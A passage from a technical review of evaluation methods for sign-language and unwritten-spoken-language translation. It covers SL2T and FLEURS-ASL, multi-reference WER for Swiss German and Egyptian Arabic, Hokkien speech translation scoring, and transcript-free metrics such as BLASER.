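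SL2T may also have more background knowledge to draw on. A model trained on a great deal of English would be unlikely to translate "Iran hostage crisis" as "Iraq hostage crisis", even if the sign was unclear. That is a legitimate advantage when someone signs about history, but it won't help with the time of a dentist's appointment. The model's training data could even include the answers, because FLORES sentences come from Wikipedia and are widely available. Tanzer warned of this possibility in 2024.

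The test also differs from how people use the product. The interpreters prepared for hours and signed with both hands in front of a clean background, whereas someone dictating to a phone often holds it in one hand. Google DeepMind worked on one-handed signing, fairness to left-handed signers and preventing the model from inventing text when nobody is signing. The announcement gives no scores for these, and FLEURS-ASL can't measure most of them, because only one of its five interpreters signs mainly with the left hand and none is holding a phone.

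In a better comparison, several Deaf translators would translate the same clips as SL2T. Deaf raters would then watch each clip and score all the translations without knowing which came from the model.

Google DeepMind lists errors in rare signs, rapid fingerspelling, passive constructions, classifiers and tense. In one of its examples, a feathered bird of prey with claws like a Velociraptor's became a creature that "eats grey", with no claws. In another, games that had kicked off at ten became games that start at ten. A tense error hardly matters in a web search, but a witness statement or a message to a doctor may depend on whether something has already happened. These errors fit the limit on use quoted in the headline of a trade-press report, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* (Glenn, 2026).

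SL2T is also limited by its body points, which come from MediaPipe Holistic, the software Tanzer used in 2024. He wrote then that such points leave out meaningful features such as the tongue and can't represent people with an unusual number or form of fingers. More training data can't fix this, since the information is missing from the input. Google DeepMind chose body points for privacy, because the phone can discard the video immediately.

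### Missing tests, narrow tests and missed grammar

Most sign languages have no test. About 124 of those in Ethnologue's list appear in none of the datasets that Ni and colleagues surveyed. Developers can't report scores for these languages, so a model's poor performance on them would not appear in its results.

FLEURS-ASL gives some idea of what it would take to add a sign language to a general benchmark. Eight hours of video and about 40 hours of preparation would cost a technology company little, but the work depends on skilled Deaf translators who agree to appear in public videos. FLORES has the same articles in some 200 languages, so a Deaf translator in Kenya could start from the Swahili text instead of the English. People fluent in the sign language would still have to record and check the signing.

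In other cases, a test exists for only one of the many languages a system supposedly handles. SL2T learned from more than 50 sign languages, but Google DeepMind's announcement gives a benchmark score only for ASL. *YouTube-SL-25* (Tanzer and Zhang, 2025) collects videos in more than 25 sign languages, but such a collection makes a poor permanent test because videos get deleted. A good ASL score is weak evidence of how well a system handles other sign languages. In Meta's listening test, English lost a tenth of a point when the passages were spoken, while the average language lost eight points, and the amount of available data varies at least as sharply among sign languages. Google would need a separate test for each language it adds to the phone, made by signers of that language.

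A test's score can also miss part of a language's grammar. CNSL-bench and WLASL300 contain only single signs, so a model could get everything right without being able to tell who gave what to whom. FLEURS-ASL has whole sentences, but they are nearly all encyclopedic statements, so a system that failed to detect the raised eyebrows of a yes-no question would lose very little. The ASL model that Karabüklü and colleagues tested had this fault, and its BLEURT scores did not reflect it.

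Testers who can't see the probabilities that those minimal pairs need could use a system's text output instead. They could film a Deaf signer producing YOU READY with raised brows and again with a neutral face, do the same for a hundred other sentences, and count the pairs where the system writes a question for the first version and a statement for the second. A system that always writes statements would score zero. Anyone with a supported phone and a few fluent signers could run this test on SL2T.

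## Spoken languages without a standard spelling

More than 40 percent of the world's languages have no written form, according to *Speech-to-Speech Translation For A Real-world Unwritten Language* (Chen, Tran and colleagues, 2022). Many others have a script but no agreed spelling. Researchers who test speech systems for these languages work only with sound, so any problems they share with sign language researchers probably come from the lack of a written standard, not from the visual channel.

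### Several correct spellings

Swiss German dialects have no official spelling. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, give these three sentences:

- A: Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde.
- B: Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde.
- C: Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde.

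A and B both mean that six members of staff have been treated for injuries. C means that they were punished because of injuries. With A as the reference, B has three wrong words out of seven, a WER of 43 percent. C has the wrong meaning but only one wrong word, a WER of 14 percent.

Aepli and colleagues compared BLEU and several learned scores with native speakers' ratings of translations into two Swiss German dialects. All the scores were unreliable, especially on single sentences. Training a learned score on 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web, or on text with artificial typos, helped somewhat.

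Multi-reference WER, which Ali, Magdy and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Multi-Reference WER for Evaluating ASR for Languages with No Orthographic Rules*, lets several people transcribe the same recording, each in their own spelling. A program lines up all the transcripts with the system's output and accepts a word if any transcriber wrote it in that position. Suppose A and B are two transcripts of one recording, and a system writes a mixture of them with the wrong verb:

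| System output | Sächs | Mitarbeiter | si | wäg | Verletzige | beschtraft | worde |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript A | Sechs | Mitarbeiter | si | wäge | Verletzige | behandlet | worde |
| Transcript B | Sächs | Mitarbeiter | sy | wäg | Verletzige | behandlet | worde |
| Accepted | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The WER is 3/7 against A and 2/7 against B, but only 1/7 against both together, and the one remaining error is the real one. A missing word counts as an error only if every transcriber wrote a word there, and an extra word only if none did. Because the transcripts can differ in length, the formula divides by the system's correct words (C) plus its substitutions and deletions:

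multi-reference WER = (S + D + I) / (S + D + C)

Ali, Magdy and colleagues had five crowd workers transcribe 3.6 hours of Egyptian Arabic. Two workers produced identical text for only 2.2 percent of the clips, and the median word error rate (WER) between workers was 59 percent. The speech recogniser's WER averaged 71.4 percent when scored against one transcript, 53.4 percent against two and 39.7 percent against all five.

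Part of that drop comes automatically from adding references, as it does with BLEU, and the recogniser may match some words only because it made the same mistake as a transcriber. When at least two workers had to agree with the recogniser on a word, its error rate was 50.7 percent, still well below 71.4 percent. The workers may also have been careless. *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (Ali, Vogel and Renals, 2017) used four transcribers for Egyptian YouTube videos, and any two of them differed by only 8 to 23 percent. The best system's error rate averaged 37.5 percent against single transcripts and was 29.3 percent against all four.

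Later work has looked for easier ways to collect the variants. *WERd* (2017) mined them from Twitter. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro list acceptable spellings for each word of a transcript. Native speakers of 22 languages then corrected the lists, which took 1.2 minutes per utterance, half as long as a new transcript. Accepting the variants shrank Gemini's gap behind the recogniser Canary from 18.1 points to 11.5, so more than a third of the apparent gap came from the spelling rules. Gemini had drafted the variants on which it was tested, which may have helped it a little. *asr_eval* (Sedukhin and Kostin, 2026) extends the alignment method to long Russian recordings.

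### Transcribing Hokkien to score it

Like sign language production, speech translation for an unwritten language is hard to evaluate because its output has no text to compare. More than 70 percent of Taiwan's population speaks Taiwanese Hokkien, which some people write in Chinese characters and others in one of several romanised scripts. *TaigiSpeech* (2026) reports that no script has yet come into general use.

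Chen, Tran and colleagues, at Meta, built systems that translate between spoken English and spoken Hokkien. They evaluated the Hokkien output in three steps:

1. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated Hokkien into Tâi-lô, a romanised script that marks each syllable's sound and tone.
2. A program compares the result with a Tâi-lô transcript of a person saying the same sentence.
3. It computes BLEU on syllables instead of words.

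The recogniser gets 9.1 percent of syllables wrong on a separate test of human speech. If those errors fell at random, a perfect translation would score about 79 BLEU, since one wrong syllable can affect up to four four-syllable sequences. Chen, Tran and colleagues measured a lower limit of 53.4 by passing real Hokkien recordings through their own speech generator and scoring the result, so the generator must also reduce the score. Their best system scored 7.5 BLEU.

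The gap between translation directions can shrink when scores are measured against their ceilings. One design scored 7.3 into Hokkien and 12.5 into English. Real English sentences, synthesised and scored in the same way, reached 78.5, so the design achieved 16 percent of the ceiling into English, compared with 14 percent into Hokkien.

Spelling can do far more damage than this. In *Assessing Evaluation Metrics for Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Salesky, Mäder and Klinger (2021) had a program read sentences aloud, transcribed the audio with a commercial speech recogniser and compared the transcript with the original text, without any translation.

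| | Standard German | Bern dialect | Zurich dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers' rating (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| BLEU after transcription | 75.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| BLEU on characters | 94.9 | 50.3 | 58.2 |

Listeners found the Zurich speech almost as good as the German, but its BLEU score was only a twentieth as high, probably because the recogniser had learned different spelling conventions from those in the test text. Meta avoided much of this mismatch by training its recogniser on Tâi-lô transcripts from the same project as its test set.

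Other testers score Hokkien speech recognisers against Mandarin text. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breeze Taigi* with 30 public announcements of about half a minute each. Their own recogniser had the lowest character error rate, 30.13 percent, but three others were within 2.4 points, too small a gap to rank them on 15 minutes of speech. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect recogniser would not necessarily reach zero. Gemini 3 Flash writes Hokkien in Hokkien characters, so it had to translate its transcripts into Mandarin before they could be scored. This is very close to scoring German Sign Language against a German sentence, even though no video is involved.

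### Comparing speech with speech

BLASER, a score that Chen, Duquenne and colleagues (2022) presented in *BLASER*, needs no transcript. An encoder turns each recording into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, trained so that recordings with the same meaning get similar numbers in any language. The simple version averages two similarities:

BLASER = ½ [cos(source, output) + cos(reference, output)]

If the output has a similarity of 0.8 to the original speech and 0.6 to the reference recording, the score is 0.7. The other version feeds the embeddings, with their products and differences, into a small network that learns to predict human ratings. Bilingual annotators rated how well the output kept the source's meaning, giving more than 40,000 ratings in seven language directions. The table shows the correlation with those ratings on single sentences.

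| Score | Hokkien to English | Average of seven directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, then BLEU | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Transcript, then the best learned text score | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| BLASER, simple version | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| BLASER, trained on ratings | 0.61 | 0.58 |

BLASER's training ratings included no Hokkien, so what it learned from other languages carried over. But the experiment translated from Hokkien into English, which recognisers transcribe well, so it doesn't show how BLASER would do on translations *into* an unwritten language. The encoder also relied on text, because its training matched Hokkien speech to Mandarin and English sentences, which are available as subtitles in Hokkien dramas.

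Newer scores improve modestly on BLASER. *S2SCORE* (Arya, Bhattacharjee and Prasanna, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.631 with human ratings of meaning, against 0.606 for BLASER 2.0. All five of its language pairs go from a written language into English, and the score was trained on ratings that another program gave to transcripts. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents BLASER 3, whose embeddings should generalise to thousands of languages. Human ratings are hard to collect for many of these languages. In several translation directions, raters gave the lowest mark to more than 80 percent of the first batch, and the team stopped collecting ratings.

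Researchers still usually evaluate speech translation for written languages using transcripts. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) assembles 46 scores because the field had no shared procedure, and uses Whisper to transcribe the output. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) cites a finding that text-based scores often agree with human judgments better than BLASER 2.0 does.

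The recent result most relevant to signing is that these scores often miss meaning carried only by the sound of the original. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, used pairs of translations in which only the sound shows which is right. The correct French translation of "I am tired", for example, depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Other pairs depend on stress, pauses or intonation. BLASER 2.0 scored the right translation higher 51 to 52 percent of the time, which is about chance. SpeechQE, which combines a speech encoder with a language model, did so 20 to 38 percent of the time, though ties counted as wrong. Züfle and colleagues give three likely causes: the encoders don't reliably keep this information, the scores depend too much on the translation and too little on the audio, and the training ratings contain few such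 cases.

### Speech and signing compared

None of these speech researchers tested their scores on signing, so the lessons for sign languages are inferences from two separate literatures.

| | Loosely written speech | Signing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down the form | Tâi-lô: recogniser gets 9.1% of syllables wrong | HamNoSys: two trained students differ by about 31% |
| Recordings | 30,000 hours of Hokkien drama; 680,000 hours for Whisper | 3,207 public hours in 25 languages; 100,000 private hours |
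| Recogniser output | Sounds or letters | Glosses or a translation |
| Real human output after automatic scoring | 53.4 BLEU (Hokkien) | 15.1 BLEU (Swiss sign dictionary) |
| Overlapping signals | Tone, stress and intonation | Both hands, brows, mouth, torso and places in space |

Linguists can write any spoken language in the International Phonetic Alphabet. HamNoSys is the nearest equivalent for signs, but transcribing with it is slow, and far fewer people know it. Speech recognisers can also be built with little data. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (2026) describes one for Ikema, a traditionally unwritten language of Japan, that reached a character error rate of 14.8 percent with 6.33 hours of speech, about half the length of the German weather benchmark. The paper warns that such a system may favour a script the community has not chosen. The same concern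 applies to SignWriting.

Speech recognition is not mature for every language. On 50 under-served languages, *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) measured character error rates of 50 to 85 percent for general recognisers that list up to a hundred languages as supported, and 28 to 32 percent for omniASR, a recogniser built for rare languages. A speech recogniser nevertheless has a target output. The 15.1 in the table comes from translating signing into a spoken language, so it reflects legitimate differences in wording as well as translation mistakes, whereas the Hokkien recogniser only had to transcribe speech.

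Signals overlap in both spoken and signed languages, but to different degrees. Tone accompanies the vowel of a syllable, and Tâi-lô writes the two together, whereas raised brows can span several signs. Züfle and colleagues note that the sound of the voice may determine the translation in only a small fraction of cases. In signing, the corresponding signals carry much of the grammar.

### Which remedies carry over

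Scoring against several references is easy to adapt to sign language glosses. Two annotators who write HAPPY and REJOICE for the same sign are like two transcribers who spell a word differently, and multi-reference WER would accept both. Collecting the variants is harder because people don't write tweets in glosses. A language model can identify HAPPY and REJOICE as synonyms, but it can't tell from the words whether they name the same sign. A signer has to look at the video, or the corpus needs a database that gives each sign one name. Adding references also doesn't recover information that every annotator left out, such as raised brows.

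Transcribing and then computing BLEU won't work for signing until a recogniser can write signs down in a form that people agree on. Back-translation is still used instead, and *SignVerse-2M* (2026), a collection of two million clips in more than 55 sign languages, tests generated signing this way. Meta published its Hokkien recogniser with the test set so that everyone could score with the same one. Doing the same for signing would help immediately, and Jiang and colleagues call for such an open, standard model. It should come with its score on human signing, as the Hokkien recogniser came with its score on human speech.

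Text-free scores could in principle be used for sign languages, and SiLVERScore already compares generated signing with the meaning of a sentence. In BLASER's experiments, similarity to the source speech predicted human ratings better than similarity to the reference did (0.47 against 0.38). This suggests that a translation could be scored by comparing it directly with the signed video, without a German reference that contains words nobody signed. Such a score would first have to pass tests like those of Züfle and colleagues, with signed pairs that differ only in eyebrow position or in the direction of GIVE. It would also need an encoder that works across sign languages, which Imai and colleagues did not find.

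Comprehension questions need the least adapting, as 2M-Belebele already poses them about ASL videos. Costa-jussà and colleagues point out that testers could present the question, the passage and the answers each in speech or in text. For signing, this would allow a test with no English. Such a test would also suit sign language production. One group of Deaf viewers could watch a generated passage, another could watch a person sign the same passage, and both could answer the same signed questions. The difference between their scores would show how much less viewers understand from the generated signing, whichever signs the system chose.
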